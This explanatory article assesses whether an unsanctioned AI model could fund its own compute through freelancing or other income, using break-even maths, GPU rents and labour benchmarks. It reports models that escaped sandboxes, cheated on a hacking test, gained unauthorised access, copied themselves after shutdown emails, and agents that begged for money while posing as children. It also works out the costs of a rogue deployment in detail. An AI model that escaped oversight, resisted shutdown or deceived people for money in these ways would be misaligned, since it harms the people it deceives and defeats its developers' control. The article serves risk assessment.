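# Could an unsanctioned AI model earn enough to keep paying for its own compute?

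## What would it mean for an AI model to pay its own way?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer sets them during training, at great expense, and then stores them in a very large but otherwise ordinary file. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the model.

Running a model is called inference. The computer takes in the text so far, works out the next token (a word or part of one), then repeats the process with that token added. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. A large model requires too much arithmetic for ordinary processors, so it runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Most users rent GPUs by the hour, commonly as a node, which is one server with eight GPUs. To do more than produce text, a model also needs a program that carries out its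 output as commands (open this page, run this code, send this message) and feeds back the results. The model and this program together are called an agent.

Normally a company or a customer pays to run a model. An unsanctioned model runs without the permission or control of anyone entitled to run it, so it has no such sponsor. It could arise through self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a machine its developer does not control. Thieves could also steal the weights and then lose control of them, or someone could start an agent and abandon it. An unsanctioned model would pay its own way only if it took in at least as much money over some period as it cost to run.

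Whether a model could pay its own way is a question about money. It is separate from whether the model would try to leave its developer, which depends on its training, and whether it could leave, which depends on computer security. A model that escaped skillfully might still run out of money within a week, and an agent with no tendency to escape might earn a steady profit for the person who launched it.

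### Who supplies the computing

The size of the bill depends on where the model gets its computing, and three cases differ enough to need separate treatment.

In the first case, the model is a stolen copy of a closed model. The leading American companies keep their weights private and sell only the output. A stolen copy could hardly buy its own tokens from its developer, and no other legitimate host would have the weights. It would have to host itself, which means renting enough GPUs to hold the whole model and paying for every hour, even when they sit idle.

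The second case is an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Many companies run such models and sell the tokens they generate, so an agent built on one can move without taking the model with it. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from March 2026, explains why such an agent is easy to copy. It considers agents like those run on OpenClaw, a free, public program for running agents. A small set of text files gives each agent its identity, anyone can download the rest of the software, and the model runs on someone else's servers. Copying the agent therefore means copying only those files, while moving the weights of a frontier model is hard.

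An agent can also buy tokens from a closed model's developer, but that company can then cut off its access by closing an account. In the discussion under *Personality self-replicators*, the post's author expected early agents of this kind to rely on closed models, because open-weight models were then too weak at long tasks, and considered this dependence a strong point of intervention. The dependence weakens as open-weight models improve.

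The third case is a model running on machines it does not pay for, either a stranger's hijacked servers or its developer's own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and examines the risk of this happening inside AI companies. The owner of the machines gets the bill, so the model's income matters much less than how long the owner takes to notice.

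### Where the idea comes from

Earning money entered the AI safety literature as one of a set of abilities called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, described the set in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). A system has these abilities to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime"; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and surrounding program on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy has failed and adopt another.

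Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or a theft, when the weights are already out and the developer's security no longer matters. They worried about the number of copies, because once a system can pay to run more of them, an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions might do over years.

They then built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude and gave them twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to installing a small open model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the testers judged them "far from capable" of the full cluster. That verdict is worthless as a measure of present models. The tasks also didn't directly test the first item on the list, since none required an agent to earn anything. One involved setting up a Bitcoin wallet that could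 receive payments, but the agent didn't have to receive any. For most tasks the testers gave the agents working accounts, because the agents often failed to open their own.

Three years later Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the money at the centre. Their self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces with no continuing human part in its upkeep. They describe the way there as four levels:

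1. The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing. Ending it is trivial.
2. The agent holds and spends its own funds, and its expected income covers its costs. It still depends on a particular host or account, and whoever controls that can switch it off, however much money it has.
3. The agent can set up new copies elsewhere, so that losing one machine no longer ends it, provided copies start faster than others shut them down.
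4. The agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code as platforms and markets change.

An agent can fit this scheme without having escaped its developer's control. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue a goal set by a developer, and they discuss arrangements in which the developer shares the agent's wallet or takes a cut of its surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do, because developers want to be paid. An unsanctioned model would owe nobody a cut, but its accounts would otherwise look the same, and they would have to balance at level 2.

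### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues state the threshold for level 2 as an inequality, which in words reads:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

Both sides cover the same period, a day or a week. The right-hand side is the operating cost, and break-even is the point where the two sides are equal.

The March 2026 draft of *Self-Sovereign Agent* includes a drawing of an agent that earns $5 for a job such as designing a poster and pays $0.75 in running costs. The figures are illustrative, and they are optimistic because the customer always pays. Suppose instead that the agent attempts twenty such jobs a day, spending $0.75 on each, or $15 in total, and that customers pay only for work they accept. The split below is invented.

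| Term | What it covers | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Tokens from a host, or GPU time | $8.00 |
| Tools | Outside services that charge for use, such as search, data or other models | $1.50 |
| Cloud | A small server and storage for the agent's program and files | $2.00 |
| Transaction fees | Charges for moving cryptocurrency | $0.50 |
| Retries | Tokens and calls wasted on errors and repeated runs | $3.00 |

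If customers accept three jobs in twenty, the agent takes in $15 and breaks even. It therefore needs an acceptance rate of 15%, which is $0.75 divided by $5. At two in twenty it loses $5 a day, so $100 in hand lasts twenty days. At four in twenty it gains $5 a day on average.

Expected earnings are an average, so an agent that covers its costs on average can still lose money on some days. With an acceptance rate of 20%, and customers who decide independently of one another, that would happen on about one day in five. A run of such days early on could leave the agent unable to pay for its compute, so Qu and colleagues have it keep reserves.

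Daily costs differ a good deal between the three cases. The agent in the example buys tokens as it needs them, so its largest cost falls when work is short. A stolen closed model would owe rent whether or not it had work. At a notional $20 an hour for a node, that comes to $480 a day, or ninety-six accepted posters, before any other costs. It would therefore need high utilisation, meaning that most of the rented capacity did useful work. If a model ran on machines it did not pay for, somebody else would bear the costs of inference, cloud and retries. Its remaining costs would be $2 a day, which one accepted poster would cover.

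Qu and colleagues concede that, in the near term, costs may exceed what an agent can earn. But they argue that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, because a narrow line of work or an occasional good spell is enough. This argument is stronger for an agent that buys tokens, which can wait out a bad month on a cheap server, than for a self-hosted model. If a self-hosted model stops paying rent, it loses the machine it runs on, and something else has to be running to start it again.

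They acknowledge that few tests measure revenue and cost together. In one of their examples, an agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They don't say how much the posts cost to produce, so it's impossible to tell whether the agent covered its costs.

### Escapes up to December 2026

AI agents have escaped the environments where their developers meant to keep them. The best-documented case came in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, and were looking for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and attributes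 it largely to cheating, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, and agents working together through unapproved channels.

OpenAI's account of the incident describes no attempt by the agents to earn money, and OpenAI did not report in either of its statements that a copy of the weights left the company. The agents acted on other people's systems while OpenAI paid for the inference, so the incident is closest to the third case. OpenAI was also able to end it by deactivating and encrypting the research model chiefly responsible. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, observes that a model nobody could locate or shut off would be a different and harder problem.

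Nolan lists two earlier escapes from test environments that spring, one by an Anthropic model that had been told to try and one by another OpenAI model. After the July disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and, according to Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data.

There is less evidence on whether models would try to leave for good. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Nolan interviewed, pointed out that the models in July never departed from the goal they had been given. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software of its public product.

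METR's report covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

A later, weaker claim comes from one developer's November post on X, reported in EconoTimes' *Gemini 4 Neon Made Server Copies in Two Tests, Developer Says* (2026). The developer said an agent set up working copies of itself on other servers in two tests, in one case after emails about a shutdown. Google does not publish Gemini's weights, so presumably the agent copied only its own files and the copies still called Google's model.

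### Has any model lived on its own income?

No unsanctioned AI model is publicly known to have paid its own way, and the known candidates do not come close. A model that had done so quietly would be missing from the public record, so this does not prove that it has never happened.

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. They count Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, as partially self-sovereign. They add that most agents of that type depend on a single source of money, typically their own cryptocurrency token.

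The boldest claim is that an agent called Sami survived by freelancing. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese project gave six agents $600 each and left them alone, and the other five ran out of money. Enterprise DNA warns that the story rests on one thread on X. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, a post on a blog that appears to belong to the same agent, reports that inference cost about $30 a day, income averaged 63 cents a day, and all five of the agent's sales channels had failed within the first forty days. If both sets of figures are right, the starting $600 and the $50 of earnings cover only $650 of the spending. The other $1,700 or so must have come from somebody else, which would make Sami a sponsored agent, at level 1.

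Other attempts had similar results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue and about $2,800 in inference costs. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, describes an agent that earned money only from bounties posted by humans. The proposal also counts 15,155 listings in August 2026 on x402, a payment network through which agents can sell services to one another. The listings had a combined turnover of about $32,000 in thirty days, but a single gift-card service accounted for 68% of that, and the median listing made two cents a month.

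Some agents have started asking people for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a flood of emails in which agents, some posing as children, beg for $20 and warn that they will otherwise be shut down. The philosopher Henry Shevlin received a politer email from an agent looking for paid freelance work to keep up its token budget, and he posted about it online. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes seeing the thread, writing to the agent and paying it $8 for a piece about itself. Wages and charity both count as revenue under the break-even condition, so the $8 counts too. At Sami's rate of spending, it would have lasted a little over six hours.

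## What would it cost to keep running?

Sami reportedly spent about $30 a day on inference. An agent that hosted a large model itself would spend roughly 45 to 60 times as much at November 2026 GPU rental prices. Most of that money would go toward memory, because a GPU can run a model quickly only if the weights are already loaded in its memory.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model is the number of its weights, also known as parameters. The memory it needs is that number times the bytes each one takes up, plus some working memory for the text in hand:

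memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers long stored each parameter in two bytes. Many now round the parameters to fewer digits, which makes the file much smaller and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Nearly all of them are stored in half a byte each, so the weights come to about 800 GB, compared with 3,200 GB at two bytes each. The exact figure is a little higher. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a profile by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, most of the remaining parameters take a full byte, and the finished version of August 2026 has 1.7 trillion parameters.

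V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the subset changes from token to token and the GPUs have to keep all the parameters in memory.

Nvidia's H100, a GPU in wide use since 2023, has 80 GB of memory, so a node of eight has 640 GB, too little for V4-Pro. The newer B200 has 179 GB, according to the listings in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, so a node of eight has 1,432 GB, about 630 GB more than V4-Pro needs.

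The node needs the spare memory for the "KV cache", the intermediate results a model stores for every token so far. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text before writing each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and every copy of an agent running on the node needs its own. DeepSeek designed V4-Pro to keep the cache small. At a million tokens, it takes up a tenth of the memory that the previous model, V3.2, would have needed.

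The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders can't tell how much memory a stolen copy would need, and it could be more than V4-Pro needs. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, its parameters would take up 1,400 GB, which leaves a node of eight B200s with almost no working memory. Kimi K3 needs either two of these nodes or one node of B300s, a later chip with 269 GB of memory.

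The memory needed for a given level of ability is falling, though. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek judged about as good as V4-Pro when it compared the two before their final stage of training, although the new model scored lower on a test of long documents (45.2 against 51.5). At half a byte per parameter, its weights need 276 GB, which two B200s can hold. At the bottom of the range, a 30-billion-parameter model needs only 15 GB and fits on an RTX 3090, an old gaming card with 24 GB.

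### What the hardware rents for

GPU rental has no single market price. On 21 November 2026, a B200 cost $6.94 an hour and an H100 $3.10, according to the rental indexes listed in Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. A week later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported $9.52 and $2.95, without naming the index it used. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives $7.99 and $3.92 as the median prices that cloud providers advertised in November.

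The estimates disagree partly because publishers count different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals at specialist GPU clouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) adds that most GPUs are rented under contracts of six months or more, at unpublished, negotiated prices. A newcomer renting by the hour would normally pay the advertised price, so the upper part of each range is the better guide to its costs.

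A node of eight B200s costs $1,332 a day at Silicon Data's price and $1,828 at the price EconoTimes reported. That is $55 to $76 an hour, compared with only $20 for the notional node in the poster example. The table shows the same calculation for the other models, with Silicon Data's price as the low end and EconoTimes' as the high end. For the RTX 3090, it uses the typical marketplace listing of about 20 cents an hour.

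| Model | Memory for weights | Hardware that holds it | Rent per day | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | Eight B300s | $1,460 to $2,080 | $532,000 to $760,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 800 GB | Eight B200s | $1,330 to $1,830 | $486,000 to $667,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 276 GB | Two B200s | $330 to $460 | $122,000 to $167,000 |
| A 30-billion-parameter model | 15 GB | One RTX 3090 | About $5 | About $1,700 |

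A patient buyer might pay less. Eight H200s, an improved version of the H100 with 140 GB each, could also hold V4-Pro. At the advertised median of $4.61 an hour each, they would cost $885 a day. Sarı found H200 prices from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour in one day's catalogue, although some were out of stock. EconoTimes' late-November price of $6.88 would eliminate most of the saving.

These rents exclude storage and network charges, which vary by provider, and anything an agent might pay for search, data and proxies (relay servers that carry its web traffic). In the poster example, the invented costs for tools, a small server and fees came to $4 a day. That would add about 0.3% to the rent of a B200 node running a large model, but nearly double the cost of running a small model on an RTX 3090.

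### From rent to the cost of a token

*Tokenomics, behind the scenes*, a post by the hosting company Umans, sets out how to turn a rent into a cost per token:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

A GPU that rents for $4 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $1.11 per million. At 10,000 tokens a second, the cost is 11 cents per million.

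Such differences in speed are realistic because a GPU can work for many users at once. For each step it has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes up much of the time. It can then use those weights to advance many users' texts with little more delay than for one. A machine that serves a single user therefore wastes most of its capacity. Serving very many users at once makes tokens cheap, but each user waits longer.

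SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* reports results for V4-Pro from a test that replays real coding-agent sessions. When each session received 75 tokens a second, a million tokens cost 6.1 cents on B200s. That figure assumes $1.73 per chip-hour, an estimate of what a chip costs a very large cloud company that owns it. Together, these figures imply that each chip handled about 7,900 tokens a second. At that rate, a tenant renting the same chip for $6.94 to $9.52 an hour would pay 24 to 34 cents per million tokens.

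The model reads most of those tokens rather than writing them. Before each action, an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps, then writes a few hundred tokens. On Umans' servers, the average request carries about 134,000 tokens of context and produces about 800 tokens of output. The servers had already processed 96.8% of that context and kept the results in the KV cache, so they processed only about 4,300 new tokens of input. If an agent loses its cache, for instance by moving to another machine, all 134,000 tokens have to be processed again.

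All these costs apply only if the node is busy around the clock. Otherwise, the true cost is the calculated cost divided by utilisation. At 10% utilisation, 24 cents per million tokens becomes about $2.45.

The cost also depends on the operator's skill. *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* cites a report by Nvidia that better software alone cut the cost of tokens on B200s to a fifth in two months, on one benchmark. At the low chip prices an owner would pay, the post puts the cost of running Kimi K3 at 6 to 40 cents per million tokens on a single node of B300s, depending on speed, and at 70 cents to $2 on two nodes of B200s, which have to pass data to each other over a network. Stolen weights don't include the developer's software for running the model. Whoever held them would have to write or adapt a replacement, and their costs would probably be higher at first than the best operators achieve.

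### How many copies one node can serve

The same node can run several copies of an agent, which would divide the rent among them. In SemiAnalysis' test of V4-Pro on B200s, the machine handled about 13 sessions at 75 tokens a second each, 8 at 110, or 4 at 145. SemiAnalysis does not state the number of chips. V4-Pro needs at least five B200s, so the calculations below assume one node of eight.

| Speed of each copy | Copies at once | Cost per million tokens, at market rents | Rent per copy per day |
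|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens a second | About 13 | $0.24 to $0.34 | $102 to $141 |
| 110 tokens a second | About 8 | $0.33 to $0.46 | $167 to $228 |
| 145 tokens a second | About 4 | $0.63 to $0.87 | $333 to $457 |

A copy running alone on the node would have to earn $1,330 to $1,830 a day, which is 267 to 366 accepted posters at $5 each. If thirteen copies shared the node, each would need 21 to 29 accepted posters a day.

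Copies cost even less to run at slower speeds. SemiAnalysis puts V4-Pro at 1.1 cents per million tokens on B300s when each session gets 50 tokens a second, and reports that this is 47% more than on B200s. That implies a B200 cost of about three quarters of a cent, an eighth of the cost at 75 tokens a second. If the number of sessions rises in proportion, one node could serve around a hundred copies at $13 to $18 a day each. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that running a group of copies slowly could bring the cost of each down to what a casual freelancer might earn.

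Together, however, a hundred copies still have to earn at least $1,330 a day, and they need enough paying work for all hundred. If only five find any, each of the five has to earn $266 to $366 a day. The copies would also have the same abilities and tend to bid for the same jobs, so the hundredth would probably earn less than the first.

### Hosting the model or buying tokens

An open-weight agent that buys its tokens doesn't have to rent a node. The host it buys from has two advantages over a tenant with one node. SemiAnalysis estimates that if the host owns its chips, they may cost it as little as a quarter of the market rent. The host also has many customers, so when one has no work for the machine, another usually does.

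*Tokenomics, behind the scenes* puts the market price of Kimi K3 at about 50 cents per million tokens for the mix of reading and writing that agents do. At that price, an average step of 134,800 tokens costs a little under seven cents, and Sami's $30 a day would buy about 445 steps. A copy running nonstop at the pace of SemiAnalysis' 75-token test would use about 420 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $210. Hosting a single copy of V4-Pro would cost at least six times as much.

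Renting a node is cheaper than buying tokens only at a large volume. At 50 cents per million tokens, a day's rent would buy 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, enough for six to nine copies working around the clock. The threshold for V4-Pro is probably higher. Kimi K3 costs about nine times as much as V4-Pro to run on B300s, so a host could sell V4-Pro's tokens for much less than 50 cents per million and still make money.

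Even the RTX 3090 may not be good value. The $4.70 a day it costs would pay for about 70 steps by Kimi K3, a model with some ninety times as many parameters as the one the card can hold. Umans points out that cheap tokens from a weak model save nothing if a stronger model would have finished the job at the first attempt. A small model on its own card does have the advantage that no token seller can cut it off, although whoever rents out the card still can.

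A stolen closed model has to rent hardware, so it would have to earn hundreds of dollars a day more than an open-weight agent to cover its costs. It might be more capable than any model its open-weight competitors could use, but that lead is short. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best closed models by three to six months. The stolen model would therefore have a few months to earn the extra money before an open-weight model caught up, and after that it would do the same work at a higher cost.

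### Why rents rose while token prices fell

The cost of renting GPUs to run a model fell until late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a composite H100 price of $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and about $2.80 by the end of 2025. Most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

The price of renting an H100 GPU on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributed this to a surge in demand from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, open-weight models, and tools that generate images and video. Supply could not keep up. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip had risen in a year, one roughly fourfold and the other roughly fivefold. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or dropped new installations.

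B200 rents rose faster. In an index by the data company Ornn that the investor Tunguz followed, they rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later, then kept rising more slowly. According to Silicon Data figures reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, short-term B200 rents rose 28% between May and November, while rents on one- and two-year contracts rose 22% and 14%.

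Token prices, by contrast, fell. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that Silicon Data's token index dropped from 79 cents to 65 cents per million tokens in the week to 21 November. Phillips attributes the drop to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The cost formula divides rent by speed, so tokens can get cheaper even as rent rises, provided speed grows faster. DeepSeek's redesign had that effect, because V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 when the context is a million tokens long. Prices can fall further if sellers in a price war accept thinner margins or losses.

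Some of the fall in the index may come from customers switching to cheaper models. Silicon Data weights each model's price by how much customers use it, so switching lowers the index even if no seller has cut a price. The bill for an agent that needs one particular model may therefore have fallen by less than the index.

The two trends favor open-weight agents over stolen models. An agent that buys tokens gets the savings as soon as its host passes them on, and it can switch to a more efficient model when one is published. A stolen model has to pay the rising rent for compute. It can improve the software that runs it, but it keeps its original design unless it can afford to retrain itself.

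Late in the year there were signs that rents might start to fall. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers believed that some AI companies had committed to more servers than they could use. Parekh's (2026) *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for chips of the B200's generation from $15.50 to about $11. Even the lower price is above all three November figures for a B200.

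### What a small buyer can get

An index price is little use to a buyer who can't find anyone to rent from. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found that short-term capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, because customers who had machines would not give them up. Some of the largest specialist clouds had stopped selling single nodes. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing available. On Amazon's cloud, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon could take back.

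Compute providers could also choose their customers, and they preferred those who would sign for a year or more and pay in advance. The contract prices that SemiAnalysis collects assume that customers prepay 25% on terms of three months or longer. In Sarı's November data, the median price of a B300 was $5.02 an hour reserved and $9.32 on demand, though the two medians come from different sets of providers. Eight B300s at the reserved price would cost about $352,000 a year, so a 25% prepayment would be about $88,000. An agent with a few hundred dollars would have to pay the on-demand rate, if it could find a provider willing to accept a customer without a legal identity.

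Supply was still patchy in November. Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings, compared with 30% for the H100 and 57% for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. These figures understate availability because many providers don't publish their stock. On the marketplaces that overfeed.news tracks, the cheapest B200 cost $5.98 an hour in mid-November and the typical one cost $11.26. Eight at the typical price would cost about $2,160 a day, well above the cost at index prices.

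Providers rent interruptible machines at a discount and keep the right to take them back. Sarı found a typical discount of 46% for the newest GPUs, which would bring a B200 down from $7.99 to about $4.34 an hour, and a node to roughly $830 a day. These machines suit jobs that can save their progress and resume later. A model whose only running copy was on that node would stop when the provider reclaimed it, as it would if the rent went unpaid.

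Ordinary rentals go down too. *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* quotes an advertised reliability of 99.46% for a node of eight B200s, which allows about 47 hours of downtime a year. A large host moves its customers to other machines when a node goes down. An agent with a single node would need a second one as a backup, which would double its rent.

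## How much could it earn from freelance work?

On platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients post jobs, freelancers bid for them, and the winner delivers the work online. This is the most obvious legal source of income for a model without a sponsor. Sami, the agent that reportedly tried to support itself this way, averaged 63 cents a day, but one agent's failure is weak evidence about what a more capable one could earn.

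### What the Remote Labor Index measures

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a better guide. It is a test made up of 240 projects, most of them past work that Upwork freelancers supplied for a fee. Each includes a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product that a professional delivered. The projects span 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The professionals took 28.9 hours per project on average. The projects' prices total $143,991, an average of about $600 each, though the median was only $200.

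An agent receives the brief and the files but not the professional's finished product. Three evaluators then compare the two versions and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the professional.

This score could understate how often an agent would get paid, because a real client never sees the professional's version and might accept worse work, especially at a lower price. The index also omits back-end software, which evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a browser, and coding is one of the things models do best. On the other hand, it omits jobs that involve talking to the client, which freelancers can rarely avoid.

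In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached about 16%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could judge before the US government restricted access to the model. Counting the rest as failures would lower the rate to 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, which matches 38 projects out of 240. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 came next at 8.3%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

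Some of the rise may reflect a more generous test. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a limit of $30 a project for the original agents, while the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 for the newest ones, or $150 for Fable 5. Each agent also had up to 24 hours a project, more than thirty professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its drafts. An unsanctioned model could copy this setup but would have to pay for it.

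The scores stop at Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2. The research group Epoch AI tested these on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A score of 65% doesn't translate into 65% of the fee, because a client who gets two thirds of what the brief asked for may well refuse to pay.

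### From accepted work to income

The expected income from one attempt is the price of the job times the chance that the client accepts the result:

expected income per attempt = price × acceptance rate

At $600 per completed job and a 15.8% success rate, a model would earn an average of $95 per attempt. A node of eight B200s rents for $1,330 to $1,830 a day, so a model hosting itself on one would need to attempt 14 to 19 jobs a day, and complete two or three, to cover the rent.

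The $600 figure is probably too high, because the jobs agents completed were cheaper than average. Mazeika and colleagues added up the prices of the projects each 2025 agent completed. The table shows each sum divided by the number of completed projects implied by that agent's automation rate.

| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
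| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | $172 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | $105 |

The 25 successes averaged $231. That is a small sample, and a stronger agent may complete higher-paying jobs. But if Fable 5's successes also averaged $231, each attempt would bring in about $36, and the node would need 36 to 50 attempts a day.

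An agent that buys its own tokens has to compare its expected income per attempt with what it spends on each attempt. At the average job price, the expected income is $95 for Fable 5, which is less than its spending limit of $150. It is $50 for Opus 4.8 and $38 for GPT-5.5, both of which have a limit of $50. The Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects would finish below them, so actual spending was lower. To make a profit, an agent paying list prices for Fable 5 would have to spend less than $95 per attempt on average, or less than $36 if it won only the cheaper kind of job.

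A stolen copy would pay rent for hardware instead, so its cost per attempt would depend on how fast it worked. Suppose it needed the same hardware as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which can run about thirteen sessions at once on a B200 node, each at 75 tokens a second. If every job took the full 24 hours that the test allowed, thirteen attempts would earn about $1,230 a day, slightly less than the rent. If jobs took six hours, 52 attempts a day would earn $4,900 at the average price, or $1,900 at the price of the 2025 successes. One node might then cover its rent if 52 clients hired the model every day.

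The index does not measure that last condition, because each project begins after the client has chosen a freelancer. A seller that won one bid in ten would have to send 140 to 190 bids a day to get its 14 to 19 jobs. If the platform kept a tenth of the price, the seller would need a ninth more jobs and bids. At an acceptance rate of 15.8%, roughly five in six clients would be dissatisfied, and on most platforms they could say so in a review.

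### Taking only the work it does well

An agent can choose which kinds of job to accept. Mazeika and colleagues found that the 2025 successes were concentrated in audio editing, image generation (such as logos and advertisements), report writing, collecting data from websites, and code for interactive charts. Other tests also suggest that the acceptance rate varies a great deal with the kind of work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Few clients would give such work to an anonymous account, but the score shows that performance in a favourable field can be far above an average of 16%.

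The next table shows what selection could do for a self-hosted model. The acceptance rates of 50% and 75% are assumptions.

| Work taken | Price | Acceptance rate | Income per attempt | Attempts a day to pay for the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the average price | $600 | 15.8% | $95 | 14 to 19 |
| Everything, at the 2025 agents' average | $231 | 15.8% | $36 | 36 to 50 |
| Chosen jobs at the median price | $200 | 50% | $100 | 13 to 18 |
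| Chosen jobs at the median price | $200 | 75% | $150 | 9 to 12 |
| Small chosen jobs | $50 | 75% | $38 | 35 to 49 |

Switching from taking every job at $600 to choosing jobs at $200 barely changes how many jobs an agent must attempt to earn the same amount, because the lower price cancels most of the gain in acceptance. But half the clients are satisfied instead of one in six, and shorter jobs should use fewer tokens, which matters more to an agent that pays for its own tokens.

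Clients are buying less of the easy work that an AI agent could do. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, compares ChatGPT conversations with Upwork job posts. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only about 1.3% of the posts, and between early 2023 and early 2025 posts for it fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Data entry and data extraction also lost share over the following year, while mobile development and video gained the most. Clients seem to be doing the easy jobs themselves with the same kind of AI that an agent would use.

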